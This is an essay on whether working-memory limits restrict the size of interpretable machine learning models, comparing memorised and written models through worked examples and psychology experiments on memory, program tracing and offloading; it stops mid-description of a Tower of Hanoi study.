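# Mental simulation, written models and the limits on interpretable model size

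## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, an interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. Most models called interpretable are small. For example, doctors can estimate a patient's risk of stroke with a score based on five items in the medical history. Suppose one doctor has memorised the score. She recalls each item, decides whether it applies, keeps a running total in her head and then recalls the risk for that total. A colleague has the same score on a printed sheet. He ticks the items that apply, adds up their points and reads the risk off a table at the bottom. If the telephone rings halfway through, she may have to start again, while he can continue from his last tick.

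Both doctors run the same model and, barring slips, get the same answer, but they differ in how much they have to keep in mind. A familiar argument for small models is based on the limits of working memory, the small store in which a person keeps and manipulates information during a task. Working memory holds only a few items, so, the argument goes, a model that people can understand can have only a few parts. This fits the doctor who works from memory, but it is much less clear that it applies to her colleague, who has moved nearly everything onto paper. His sheet is an external aid, meaning anything outside the head that stores or processes information for the reader. A computer is another. The question is whether the memory limit still caps the size of an understandable model once people may use such aids, and if it does, what "size" refers to.

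### Trained models and predictions

A model in this sense is a function that takes facts about a case, usually as numbers, and returns a prediction. The constants inside the function are its parameters. For example, a straight line relating a galaxy's distance to the speed at which it recedes is a model with two parameters, the slope and the intercept.

Training is the search for parameter values that bring the model's outputs close to a set of known examples. The search aims to minimize a loss, a measure of the mismatch that is commonly the sum of the squared errors. The result is a trained model, whose parameters stay fixed. To compute a prediction, one puts an input into the formula and does the arithmetic, which anyone with the parameter values and enough time can do by hand. Münchmeyer and Shiu (2024) call this step inference in *Shallow Neural Network*, lecture slides that draw on Simon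 Prince's deep learning textbook.

### Working memory and chunks

The best-known figure for the capacity of short-term memory is seven items. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it back. For many kinds of material, they managed about seven items. Miller suspected it was a coincidence that seven recurred across different experiments. The more useful part of his paper is about what counts as an item.

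The amount of information people can repeat from memory depends on the kind of item they are given. Miller measured information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. A binary digit carries one bit, a decimal digit about 3.3, and a word drawn at random from a list of a thousand about ten. In an experiment by Hayes, which Miller reports, people repeated about nine binary digits, or nine bits, and about five words, or fifty bits. The number of items fell by almost half, and the information in them rose more than fivefold. A fixed limit in bits would have required a much larger fall in the number of items. If the limit were 23 bits, roughly the amount in seven decimal digits, people could repeat only two or three of these words.

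Miller called these items chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one unit in memory, so the amount of information it holds depends on what the person has learned. His demonstration uses the string 101000100111001110, which has far too many digits to repeat after one hearing. But someone who knows a name for every group of three binary digits (000 is 0, 001 is 1, and so on up to 7) can store the string as 504716, which is six chunks. Sidney Smith, the psychologist who ran the demonstration, drilled himself in codes of this kind until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. His other subjects, who had studied a code for five or ten minutes, improved less than their memory for ordinary digits predicted. Miller's explanation was that the translation has to be almost automatic, or the person loses part of the next group while still translating the last one. Forming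 chunks therefore takes practice, and an expert may remember as one chunk what a beginner has to remember as six.

Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, lowered the estimate to about four chunks, with averages between three and five. He defined a chunk as a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with the other chunks in use. For example, the letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most people, but four to a reader who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. To count chunks, Cowan had to choose experiments that stop people from forming new ones. Some briefly show more material than anyone can rehearse, and others make the subject keep repeating a single word while the list is presented. On this view, the older figure of seven includes help from grouping and rehearsal. Cowan thought such mixed estimates probably matter in real problem-solving,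 so four is not necessarily the right number for a doctor at work, who is free to group and rehearse.

He also left out experiments in which the display stays in view during recall, because a person can then report a few items, look again and refill the store. The figure of four thus comes from people who, unlike the doctor with the printed sheet, had nothing to look back at.

Psychologists still disagree about what is limited in working memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two camps. One holds that memory has a fixed number of slots, and the other that any number of items can share a single resource, with each item stored less precisely as more are added. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, proposed that the limit applies to temporary links between items. When his subjects got a word wrong, they mostly gave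 another word from the same list and rarely one from outside it, so they still remembered the words but had lost track of which went where. Someone who had half-learned a risk score might similarly remember all five items but give the double points to the wrong one. The store is small on all of these accounts, and "a few chunks, probably three to seven" is precise enough here.

### Three small models

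Three models will serve as examples throughout. Each is simple enough to run with a pencil.

The point score is CHADS₂, the stroke score from the opening. It applies to patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, as *A case-based approach to implementing guidelines for stroke prevention* explains. Each letter in the name stands for an item, and the subscript marks the item that counts double.

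| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage) | 2 |

The user adds the points that apply and looks up the total, here with the risks that Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, reproduce:

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
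|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points and a risk of 8.5%. A panel of experts chose the items and points in CHADS₂, so it is not strictly a trained model, but a computer can learn scores of the same form from data. Ustun and Rudin's method searches for small whole-number points, with at most five terms in one set of their tests, and converts a total s (which includes a constant) into a risk of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). One of the resulting five-term scores distinguishes poisonous from edible mushrooms, and a randomly chosen member of one class outscores a randomly chosen member of the other about 99% of the time. On a harder problem, predicting whether released prisoners would be arrested again, the figure was about 70%. Ustun and Rudin point out that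 people can use these scores without a computer or calculator, which is a large part of why medicine and criminal justice adopted them.

The decision tree is balanced, with a depth of 10. In a decision tree, the user starts at the top, answers a yes-or-no test, follows the branch for that answer to the next test, and so on until a branch ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. "Balanced" means that every route has the same length, here ten tests. The number of tests doubles at each level, so the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves.

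Such a tree fits in a printed table with one numbered row per test. The user begins at row 1. After a "no" at row k the next row is 2k, and after a "yes" it is 2k + 1. The tenth answer leads to a number between 1,024 and 2,047, which is a leaf. To spare the reader a table of 1,023 rows, let the input be a whole number x from 0 to 1,023, and let every row test whether x has reached some threshold. Row 1 has the threshold 512, row 2 has 256 and row 3 has 768. In general, row k on level d (counting the top as level 0) has the threshold

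(2(k − 2ᵈ) + 1) × 2⁹⁻ᵈ.

The prediction is a class from 0 to 9, given by the last digit of the leaf's number. For x = 700, the route runs through rows 1, 3, 6, 13, 26, 53, 107, 215, 431 and 862 and ends at leaf 1,724, so the prediction is class 4. This stand-in is artificial because a short formula generates all its rows. A tree learned from hospital records would have 1,023 separate tests of blood pressure, age and so on, with no formula behind them. At fifty rows to a page, they would fill about twenty pages.

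The third model is a neural network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden units, which are intermediate quantities between input and output. Münchmeyer and Shiu give its general form. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by constants, adds another constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The name for this clipping step is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. With constants made up for illustration, the network is:

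h₁ = max(0, 1 + 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −2 + x₁ + x₂)

h₃ = max(0, 3 − 2x₁ − 2x₂)

y = 1 + 2h₁ − 3h₂ + h₃

The network has thirteen parameters, three for each hidden unit and four for the output. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units are 4, 1 and 0 (the third was −3 before clipping), and y = 1 + 8 − 3 + 0 = 6. As long as h₁ and h₂ stay positive and h₃ stays clipped, the network reduces to y = 9 + x₁ − 5x₂. Other inputs switch different units on and off, and each combination of active units has its own linear formula.

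### Four meanings of size

Which of the three models is smallest depends on what "size" means. It can refer to the whole model, the steps per prediction (the elementary operations needed to get one output from one input), the largest single part, or the description of the method that trained the model.

| | Point score | Decision tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 5 terms | 1,023 tests, 1,024 leaves | 13 parameters |
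| Steps per prediction | 5 checks, 4 additions, 1 look-up | 10 tests, 1 leaf to read | 9 multiplications, 9 additions, 3 clippings |
| Largest part | one item with its points | one test with its threshold | the output formula, with 4 parameters |
| Training method | none; experts chose the points | none here; usually a procedure that picks one test after another | none here; usually a search for the smallest loss |

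The tree has about two hundred times as many tests as the score has terms, yet a prediction takes about the same number of steps because the user skips nearly all of the tree. A tree of depth 20 would have more than a million tests, but each prediction would use only twenty of them. The network is much smaller than either tree but takes more steps than both the score and the depth-10 tree, because every prediction uses all of its parameters. This count doesn't measure how much work each step involves. Checking whether a patient has diabetes counts as one step, and so does multiplying two decimals.

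In a network of this type, the first three quantities grow together. Münchmeyer and Shiu include an example with 100 inputs and 500 hidden units, which has 51,001 parameters and is very small by modern standards. Counted as in the table, one prediction takes about 100,000 operations, and the largest part, again the output formula, has 501 parameters instead of four. The description of the training method can stay the same, because "search for the parameter values with the smallest loss" applies to 51,001 parameters as well as to thirteen.

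These distinctions matter because people who ask for a transparent model may be asking for different things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three demands. Simulatability means that a person can work out the model's output for a given input. It concerns either the size of the whole model or the number of steps per prediction, which Lipton notes can grow at very different rates in trees. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, so the relevant size is that of the largest part. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how the learning algorithm behaves, for example that it provably converges to one solution. It concerns the training method, regardless of the resulting model's size.

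## The argument from working memory to a limit on model size

The argument from working memory is about the size of the whole model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, briefly argued that sparsity is a useful measure of interpretability for structured data, since people can handle at most seven plus or minus two "cognitive entities" at once. A sparse model has few components, such as terms in a sum or leaves in a tree. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the point in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, citing Miller. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still uses the argument, citing Miller, among others, for the view that people's limited mental resources restrict how complex their interactions with a model can be.

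Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Working memory holds only a few chunks.
2. To understand a model, a person must hold all of it in working memory at once.
3. Each term or rule in the model takes up about one chunk.
4. So an understandable model has only a few terms or rules.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The limit is about seven terms if working memory holds Miller's seven chunks, and about four if it holds Cowan's four, in which case CHADS₂, with five terms, is too big.

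### What the capacity limit covers

Premise 1 is well supported as a claim about holding things in memory, but people have often stretched it to cover reading. In July 1998 Mark Halpern, the editor for a technical writing group, wrote to Miller because his director had ruled that lists and procedures in the group's documentation should have no more than seven items, or perhaps nine. Halpern suspected that the rule came from a misreading of the 1956 paper, and asked Miller to confirm that the paper did not limit the length of written lists such as the Ten Commandments.

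Miller explained that seven was a limit on immediate recall and on telling apart stimuli that differ in one dimension, such as pitch or loudness. He wrote that neither limit had "anything to do with a person's capacity to comprehend printed text". He also said that landscape architects had used his paper to get local laws passed that restricted the number of items on a billboard. This hurt small motels, which had to list their amenities because people didn't already know what they offered, as they did with the big chains.

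The letter shows that Miller did not think his paper supported a cap on what people can read and understand, so an argument for such a cap needs other evidence. But it doesn't show that no cap exists, since Miller was answering a stranger's query and reported no experiment on comprehension. Readers presumably need some sort of memory to connect the end of a long sentence with its beginning, and Miller did not say how much. The letter casts doubt on premise 2, which links memory to understanding, but not on premise 1, since Miller reaffirmed the limit on recall.

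Edward Tufte, who writes about the design of charts and documents, hosts Halpern's exchange with Miller on his website and posted his own objection in 2003. He argued that the experiments in Miller's paper tested how many unrelated, dull items people could memorise, whereas a list on a page stays in view. He asked whether anyone would apply the rule of seven to a telephone book, which has thousands of entries. The example shows that people can use a very long document without remembering it, but it is an easy case because each entry makes sense by itself. The terms of a model work together to produce an output, so a reader may need to think about several of them at once.

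Andrew Nicholls, a commenter on the same page, pointed out that following the rule can increase the load on memory. If a designer splits a crowded graph in two, a person who wants to compare Boston on one half with New York on the other has to remember where Boston was, which the original graph didn't require.

### Two tests in one definition

Premise 2 often relies on Lipton's account of simulatability, which treats two different criteria as one. Lipton writes that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate the entire model "at once". He then suggests, as a way of spelling out the same idea, that a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in "reasonable" time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. But a model can meet one criterion and fail the other. Nobody can contemplate all 1,023 tests in the depth-10 tree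 at once, though anyone with the printed table can step through the ten that matter for a given case in a minute or two.

Only the at-once test requires the whole model to be in memory. Stepping through a model takes time and care, but the parameters can stay on paper. Some of Lipton's other remarks fit the stepping test better. He cites with approval an earlier description of interpretable models as ones that a user can readily see in "visual or textual artifacts", which are external aids. He also says that the limits of human cognition restrict the ambiguity of "reasonable" to several orders of magnitude. That range is plausible for time, since a person willing to spend two hours instead of one minute can take over a hundred times as many steps, but it would be strange for working memory, because nobody can hold a hundred times as many chunks as another person.

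Later writers still required that a person be able to grasp the whole model at once, and they tied this requirement to memory. In his master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, Honegger (2018) defines simulatability this way and warns that models soon exceed the average person's short-term memory. He suggests that a linear regression with at most two variables would be simulatable, as would a tree of depth 2 with four leaves. He cites no experiment for these limits, and the limit for linear models would exclude even CHADS₂.

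Honegger took the link to memory from Christoph Molnar's online textbook. In the chapter *Scope of Interpretability*, Molnar argues that a model with more than a handful of parameters probably won't fit in short-term memory. He adds that nobody can picture the surface of a linear model with five inputs. That is a limit on visual imagination, and unlimited memory would not remove it. But he observes that people trying to understand a model usually look at its parts, such as single weights (the numbers by which a linear model multiplies its inputs). On his account, people can partly understand models they cannot hold in mind as a whole.

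One can also accept that an explanation must fit in working memory but deny that the model must. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) start from the same limit of seven plus or minus two but apply it to single decisions. One version of their measure compares a person with a reference case made up of typical values and counts the fewest features one must reset to those values to flip the decision.

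In their example, a model rates a loan applicant as high risk. The applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and left education after high school. The reference case has a mortgage, wants to borrow between $5,000 and $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. Resetting any single feature leaves the rating unchanged, but resetting both the housing and the loan amount changes it to low risk, so the count is two. The count can stay that low however many features the model has, and Sun and colleagues report that most common types of model have low counts without any modification.

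A memory limit therefore does not imply a limit on the size of the whole model, at least for an applicant who wants to know why the bank turned her down. The short explanation is less useful to an auditor who needs to know how the model treats everyone else. Finding the features to include in it also requires checking combinations. Three features give only eight combinations, but twenty give more than a million, so in practice a computer does the search.

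Without premise 2, model size still has a limit, though a much higher one. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) treats the capacity to read and the capacity to memorise as separate constraints. A language model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up 28 billion bits even at four bits per parameter. That is far more than a person could read in a year, even reading day and night. Nobody could understand such a model by reading its parameters, whatever the capacity of their working memory.

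### Terms and chunks

Premise 3 converts a limit on chunks into a limit on terms, which requires a ratio of about one term per chunk. Chunks depend on what a person has learned, so the actual ratio varies from reader to reader.

One example is 2HELPS2B, a medical score that doctors use to estimate the risk of seizures from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A learning algorithm produced the score from patient data, and its name encodes its six items, which The Hospitalist lists:

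| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | a periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 Hz | 1 |
| E | sporadic epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| L | lateralized periodic discharges, lateralized rhythmic delta activity or bilateral independent periodic discharges | 1 |
| P | "plus" features (superimposed rhythmic, sharp or fast activity) | 1 |
| S | an earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | brief rhythmic discharges that may be part of a seizure | 2 |

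Kingery, in *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, quotes Rudin, who helped to develop the score, as saying that clinicians can memorise it "just by knowing its name". For a neurologist, then, six terms may take up a single chunk. According to *Formalization of Psychological Knowledge in Answer Set Programming and its Application* (2010), short-term memory appears able to store references to concepts in long-term memory, which may explain this. The name is such a reference, but it helps only someone who already knows what it refers to. Anyone else would have to learn that L covers three patterns, and that the 2 in 2H is a frequency while the 2 in 2B is a number of points.

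A term can also take up more than one chunk. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, built a system that generates checklists in which every item counts one point. One of these checklists predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis, a lung disease. It classes a patient as high risk if at least two of four statements are true:

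- Lung function has fallen by at least 15% from its best value in five years.
- Lung function is at most 50% of the predicted value.
- Lung function is at most 30% of the predicted value.
- The patient has had intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home.

The checklist has four terms but seven numbers, counting the five-year window and the cut-off of two. A doctor who swaps the 15 days and the 20 will misjudge some patients. But anyone at or below 30% is also at or below 50%, and so is at high risk on those two items alone. A doctor who sees this can remember the two items as one fact about lung function. So the number of chunks in the same four-term checklist depends on what the doctor has understood.

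Two models with the same number of terms can differ in how hard they are to run in one's head, because some arithmetic is harder. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues chose one-point items because adding terms such as +5 and −3 takes more mental effort and may lead to mistakes under time pressure.

It is not obvious what a limit on model size should count. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) calls the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". These might be raw features, categories that mean something to an expert (such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases) or prototypes. A prototype can contain far more information than a feature, so people may not be able to handle similar numbers of each. A designer can also group terms for the reader. Rudin and colleagues describe a loan model built from several small models, such as one for length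 of credit and one for history of default, and a larger model that combines their results. They add that making a model sparser does not always make it more interpretable.

A limit of seven chunks does not imply a particular number of terms unless each chunk holds a fixed number of them. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) accepts that memory suggests some kind of capacity limit, but argues that only experiments with machine learning explanations can answer the question "how sparse?".

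### Models carried in the head

The argument is most convincing where people have to work without paper. Rudin and colleagues consider sparsity necessary for many uses in healthcare and criminal justice because practitioners need to memorise the model. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues make the same case for the bedside, where doctors face time pressure and interruptions and should be able to recall and check a score without a computer. This restriction seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In tests on eight clinical prediction tasks, their checklists did about as well as more flexible interpretable models.

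Kingery reports that after a year of using 2HELPS2B, a short score with a memorable name, doctors had cut the duration of EEG monitoring per patient by 63.6%, which let them monitor nearly three times as many patients. How much the name contributed is unclear, since a printed card would have given the same totals.

Premise 2 does not quite hold even for models that can be memorised. The doctor from the opening, who recalls her score item by item, never has to hold all of it in working memory. She is limited by how much she can learn and later recall without error, and that limit may be tighter than the length of a score suggests. The Ottawa Ankle Rules are a short set of criteria for deciding whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray. Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues (2004), in *Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules*, noted that over 90% of Canadian emergency physicians reportedly used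 the rules, but that little was known about how. In a later survey of physicians, reported in JUCM, 56.8% correctly picked tenderness at the back edge of the outer ankle bone as a criterion, and only 32.4% picked the same sign on the inner side.

Some advantages of small models have nothing to do with memory. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain one, compared with 5% of forms with five. This is a good reason to have few inputs, and it applies equally when the person using the model has all of it in writing.

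The remaining defence of premise 2 is about seeing how the terms trade off. Rudin argues that sparse models let people see how variables interact jointly and not just one by one. In Molnar's example, a model of house prices that includes floor area may give the number of rooms a negative weight, because for a given area, more rooms means smaller rooms. A reader who looks at the room weight alone will misunderstand it.

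The small network from the previous section has the same problem in a stronger form. When h₁ and h₂ are active and h₃ is clipped, raising x₁ by one raises the output by one. When only h₁ is active, the same change raises it by four. A reader has to consider all three hidden units to say how x₁ affects the output. In CHADS₂, by contrast, diabetes adds one point whatever else is true of the patient.

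Taking several parts of a model into account does not always require holding them in mind together. A reader with the network on paper can work out one unit, write down the result and go on to the next. Experiments on external aids and on combining visible information can help to show which tasks require a person to hold several parts in working memory at the same time.

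## What memory must hold with and without a written model

A person who runs the small network from the first section needs its thirteen parameters, the two inputs, the results so far and her place in the calculation. Under Premise 2, she holds all of this in working memory. How much she actually has to hold there depends on whether she can look at the model while she works and whether she can write anything down.

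### Three conditions

If she has memorised the model and has no paper, the thirteen parameters are in her long-term memory, and she recalls each one when she needs it, as the doctor does with the items of her score. Working memory holds the parameter she is using, her place in the calculation, and the live values, which are intermediate results that a later step will need. It also holds the input, unless she can read that off a chart.

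If a reader has the model and the input on paper but no pencil, she can look up a parameter, use it and forget it. She must still remember the intermediate values she needs for later steps. She must also keep track of her place in the calculation, although she can often do that by keeping a finger on the right line.

With a pencil, she can write down each result as she gets it, so she has to keep in mind only the current operation and what to do next.

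| | Memorised, no paper | Readable, nothing written | Readable, results written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | long-term memory, recalled part by part | on the page | on the page |
| Input | in memory, or on a chart | on the page | on the page |
| Live values | working memory | working memory | on the page |
| Current step | working memory | working memory, or a finger | ticks and crossings-out |

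Long multiplication mixes these conditions, because the person remembers the method and writes down the numbers. *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance* (Zhang and Patel, 2006) describes someone multiplying 965 by 273. The person recalls the meanings of the digits, the addition and multiplication tables and the procedure, sees the digits, their positions and the layout of the partial products on the page, and alternates between the two. Running a printed model with a pencil is similar, except that the instructions are also on the page.

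### Counting live values

If a reader can look at the written model but can't write anything down, the number of live values determines how much she has to remember. The counts in this subsection come from arithmetic, not from experiments on readers, and give the minimum she must remember to do a calculation.

A reader computing a weighted sum, the core of every linear model, has to remember at most two values at a time, the running total and the current product. She multiplies each input by its weight, adds the product to the total and then forgets the product. A longer sum takes more time and gives her more chances to make a mistake, but it doesn't need more memory. This memory requirement therefore doesn't support Honegger's limit of two variables for a linear model.

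A network with one hidden layer and one output requires the reader to hold three numbers at once. In the small network with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, she starts the output total at 1, the constant in the last formula. She works out h₁ = 4, multiplies it by 2 and adds the resulting 8 to the output total, which makes 9. She can now forget h₁. She holds the most numbers while working out h₂, when she must remember the output total (9), the total so far for h₂ (−2) and the product she is about to add to it (2). Once she has h₂ = 1, she subtracts 3 from the output total and forgets h₂. The third unit contributes nothing, so y = 6.

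A wider network only repeats this routine more often. The example with 100 inputs, 500 hidden units and one output has 51,001 parameters but still needs only three live values. With ten outputs, every hidden unit feeds ten totals, so the reader must either keep twelve live values or run the whole network ten times.

A second hidden layer adds to what the reader must hold in memory, because every unit in it uses every output of the first layer. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of ten units each and one output. If the reader works out the first layer's ten outputs and keeps them, she has up to thirteen live values: the ten outputs, the final total, the total for the current unit and one product. She can save one by instead keeping ten running totals for the second layer and adding to each as she finishes a first-layer unit. If she keeps none of the first layer and works it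 out again for each second-layer unit, she needs only four live values, but the number of multiplications rises from 130 to 310.

Recomputing like this saves memory but takes an impractical amount of time in deep networks. Each extra hidden layer adds one value to hold in memory at once, so a network with ten hidden layers of ten units needs twelve. But recomputing everything would take a reader about 31 billion multiplications, compared with 930 if they stored each layer's outputs.

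The same reasoning works for any formula that uses each intermediate result once. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, use (1 − 4) − (8 + 5) as an example. Each bracket produces one value, and the reader has to hold the first (−3) while she works out the second (13), so the formula needs two live values. If one side needs more live values than the other, she should do that side first, because she then has only its result to hold and the easier side fits into the freed space. The count goes up by one only when both sides need the same number. A formula that needs seven live values must therefore contain at least 2⁷ = 128 numbers, and many far longer formulas need only two or three.

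Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, face the same problem, since a processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage slots. For each variable, a compiler finds the stretch of code from where the variable gets its value to where it is last used, then checks which stretches overlap. Crichton and colleagues applied this technique to every function in Python's standard library. Some functions had up to 18 variables in use at once. People do read and repair such functions, though presumably not by running them in their heads from top to bottom.

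The counts leave out the memory needed to multiply in the head. To work out 965 × 273 without paper, a person has to hold partial products of 2,895, then 67,550, then 193,000, along with the carried digits, before arriving at 263,445, yet all of this counts as a single step. Large numbers also take up more memory than small ones. A running total of 9 is one chunk, while 260,550 is probably several, so three live values may need three chunks or ten.

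### Running things in the head

Hitch's 1978 study of mental arithmetic suggests that people are more likely to forget a value the longer they have to keep it in memory. According to Crichton and colleagues, in the model he fitted to people's errors, the chance of forgetting an intermediate result rises exponentially with the number of calculations done since. For example, someone adding 138 and 326 first adds 8 and 6 to get 14. She then has to remember the 4 while she adds the tens and the hundreds, and she becomes more likely to forget it with each calculation.

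This is a problem for the wide network with three live values. Each of its hidden units takes 100 multiplications and 100 additions, and the reader has to remember the output total through all 200 before using it again. Hitch's sums were much shorter, so the exact curve may not apply here. But it is hard to believe that anyone could do this 500 times without a pencil, even with only three numbers to remember.

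In a later experiment, Campbell and Charness (1990) taught people an eight-step method for squaring two-digit numbers, which they learned by heart. To square 23, one adds and subtracts 3 to get 26 and 20, multiplies these to get 520, and adds 3² to get 529. One has to remember the 3 almost to the end. Most errors came from memory rather than arithmetic. People used one intermediate result where they needed another.

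Crichton and colleagues looked for the same errors in people running computer programs in their heads, which is close to what the reader of a model does. They recruited online participants who could read simple Python code and told them not to use pen and paper. In the first experiment, 15 people saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, then had to recall every variable's value. They got about seven right (6.5 with letters as variable names and 7.2 with nouns). Scores varied widely, and five of the 15 people averaged nine or better with both kinds of name.

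The second experiment added arithmetic. Participants saw a program one line at a time and had to work out a value on each line, such as t where t = x − 1. Each line disappeared once they had answered, and new lines used earlier variables, so they had to remember those variables' values. A trial ended at the first wrong answer. The 14 people in the analysis reached line 7.9 of 11 on average, which Crichton and colleagues convert into a capacity of about six variables. They found no significant difference from the first experiment and conclude that single-digit arithmetic does not reduce capacity. However, each experiment had only about 15 people, and they were different people, so a modest reduction could easily have gone undetected.

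Of the 101 wrong answers in this experiment, 53 were what a participant would get by mixing up two variables. Oberauer's subjects made the same kind of mistake with lists of words. Mix-ups tended to come later than other errors, at a median of line 7 compared with line 3.5. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the more variables there are, the more wrong answers match some mix-up by chance. Some of the late apparent mix-ups may therefore have been ordinary slips in arithmetic.

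Six variables is twice what a network with one hidden layer requires. So a person can probably run such a network by looking at it, without writing anything down, if the numbers are small and the layer is narrow. She could not do this if she had to remember ten outputs from a first layer.

In the third experiment, the whole program stayed on the screen, but each line was blurred until the participant moved the mouse over it. Each program had seven lines, four with constants and three with operations. This setup corresponds to a model people can read but not write on, and the mouse movements showed which lines they went back to check. In 45% of trials, people worked from the top down, and in the other 55% they began with the last line and looked up whatever it depended on. People who began at the end returned to each line 1.37 more times on average. They had less need to remember values in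 advance, but they had to remember what they were looking for and why, which seems to have been harder.

Crichton and colleagues treat these return visits as signs of forgetting, but some participants may have found it easier to look again than to remember. Either way, a return visit is an easy remedy that people can't use when the line has disappeared. Moving the line that defined a variable farther from the line that used it had no significant effect on return visits, perhaps because a seven-line program is so short.

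Research on mechanical diagrams has found something similar. Since the early 1990s the psychologist Mary Hegarty has studied how people work out the motion of pulleys from a drawing. She reports in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* that people in a 1992 experiment took longer to judge a pulley the further it was from the pulled end of the rope. If they had imagined the whole system at once, they should have taken about as long for every pulley. Their eyes moved over the pulley in question and the parts before it, but not the parts after it. They were evidently working through the system one part at a time, although in a real pulley system everything moves as soon as someone pulls the rope. People with weak spatial skills made most of their errors towards the end of the chain.

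Hegarty, in *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, built a computer simulation of this process for a system with eight parts: two pulleys, five stretches of rope and a weight. The program read parts from the diagram into a limited store and inferred each part's motion from that of its neighbour. It reached the weight when the store had room for four items, but with room for only three it stopped two-thirds of the way through, because each new part weakened its memory of the others. Hegarty then added rules that deleted a part once the program had inferred its motion and no unfinished neighbour depended on it. These rules let the program work through all eight parts with room for three items.

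The improved program kept only its live values. Because it is a simulation, it doesn't prove that good reasoners do the same, and Hegarty thinks that differences in both capacity and strategy play a role. But it does show that a store of three items can handle a system with more than three parts. The method works only if the system can be broken into parts. Some mechanical problems can't be, and success on those depends more on spatial ability.

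The lowest limit comes from a task in which people imagined movement. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) reports nine preregistered experiments with 313 people in total. Participants watched one or two animated objects and then imagined the motion continuing up to a set point. With one object, their estimates agreed well with the true motion. With two, their responses fitted a model in which people simulate one object at a time, but not a model in which they simulate both together. Very strong cues that the two objects belonged together reduced this effect but did not remove it. The result astonished the researchers, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025).

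People do better with objects they can see. According to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, they can typically follow three or four moving objects, but only one or two if they also have to remember which is which. Still pictures seem easier to imagine than movement. A researcher who worked on a study of visual imagery writes in Undark that an effect used to measure imagery fell to chance once people had to imagine about three or four items.

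The limit of "one moving object" concerns imagining things like a bouncing ball rather than handling numbers, so it shouldn't be read as a limit on the number of terms in a model. It does bear on Lipton's wish that a person should contemplate the entire model "at once". If this means imagining all the parts working together, people may be unable to do it even for a model with two parts. The limit doesn't affect a reader who goes step by step, because she imagines only one thing happening at a time.

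### What external aids change

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for shifting some of the work of remembering or calculating onto something outside the head. People often do this for convenience, and they differ in when they do it. Kirsh (2010) gives the example of a sentence about the geometry of a triangle. Someone with a good imagination and some knowledge of geometry can understand it without drawing anything, but most people reach for pencil and paper. Few people would draw a sketch to understand a simpler sentence, such as one saying that the soup is boiling over.

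What people offload can be the rules of a task as well as its intermediate results. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested the effect of moving rules out of memory with versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one rearranges objects of different sizes. Their participants played a waitress who has to get three oranges to the right customers under up to four rules:

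1. Move only one orange at a time.
2. Move an orange only to a plate where it will be the largest.
3. Take only the largest orange from a plate.
4. Never leave the smallest and the largest on a plate without the middle one.

In one experiment, 24 students had to memorize the rules and recite them twice without error before playing. Each played four games, with one, two, three and four rules. In a second experiment, another 24 students played equivalent games but had to learn only the first rule, because the objects' physical properties prevented them from breaking the others. In one game, full cups of coffee replaced the oranges and had to be stacked. Putting a small cup on a larger one would have spilled the coffee, and students could not remove a cup while another stood on it. In the game with all four rules, the cups' shapes kept the smallest and the largest from being stacked directly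 on each other.

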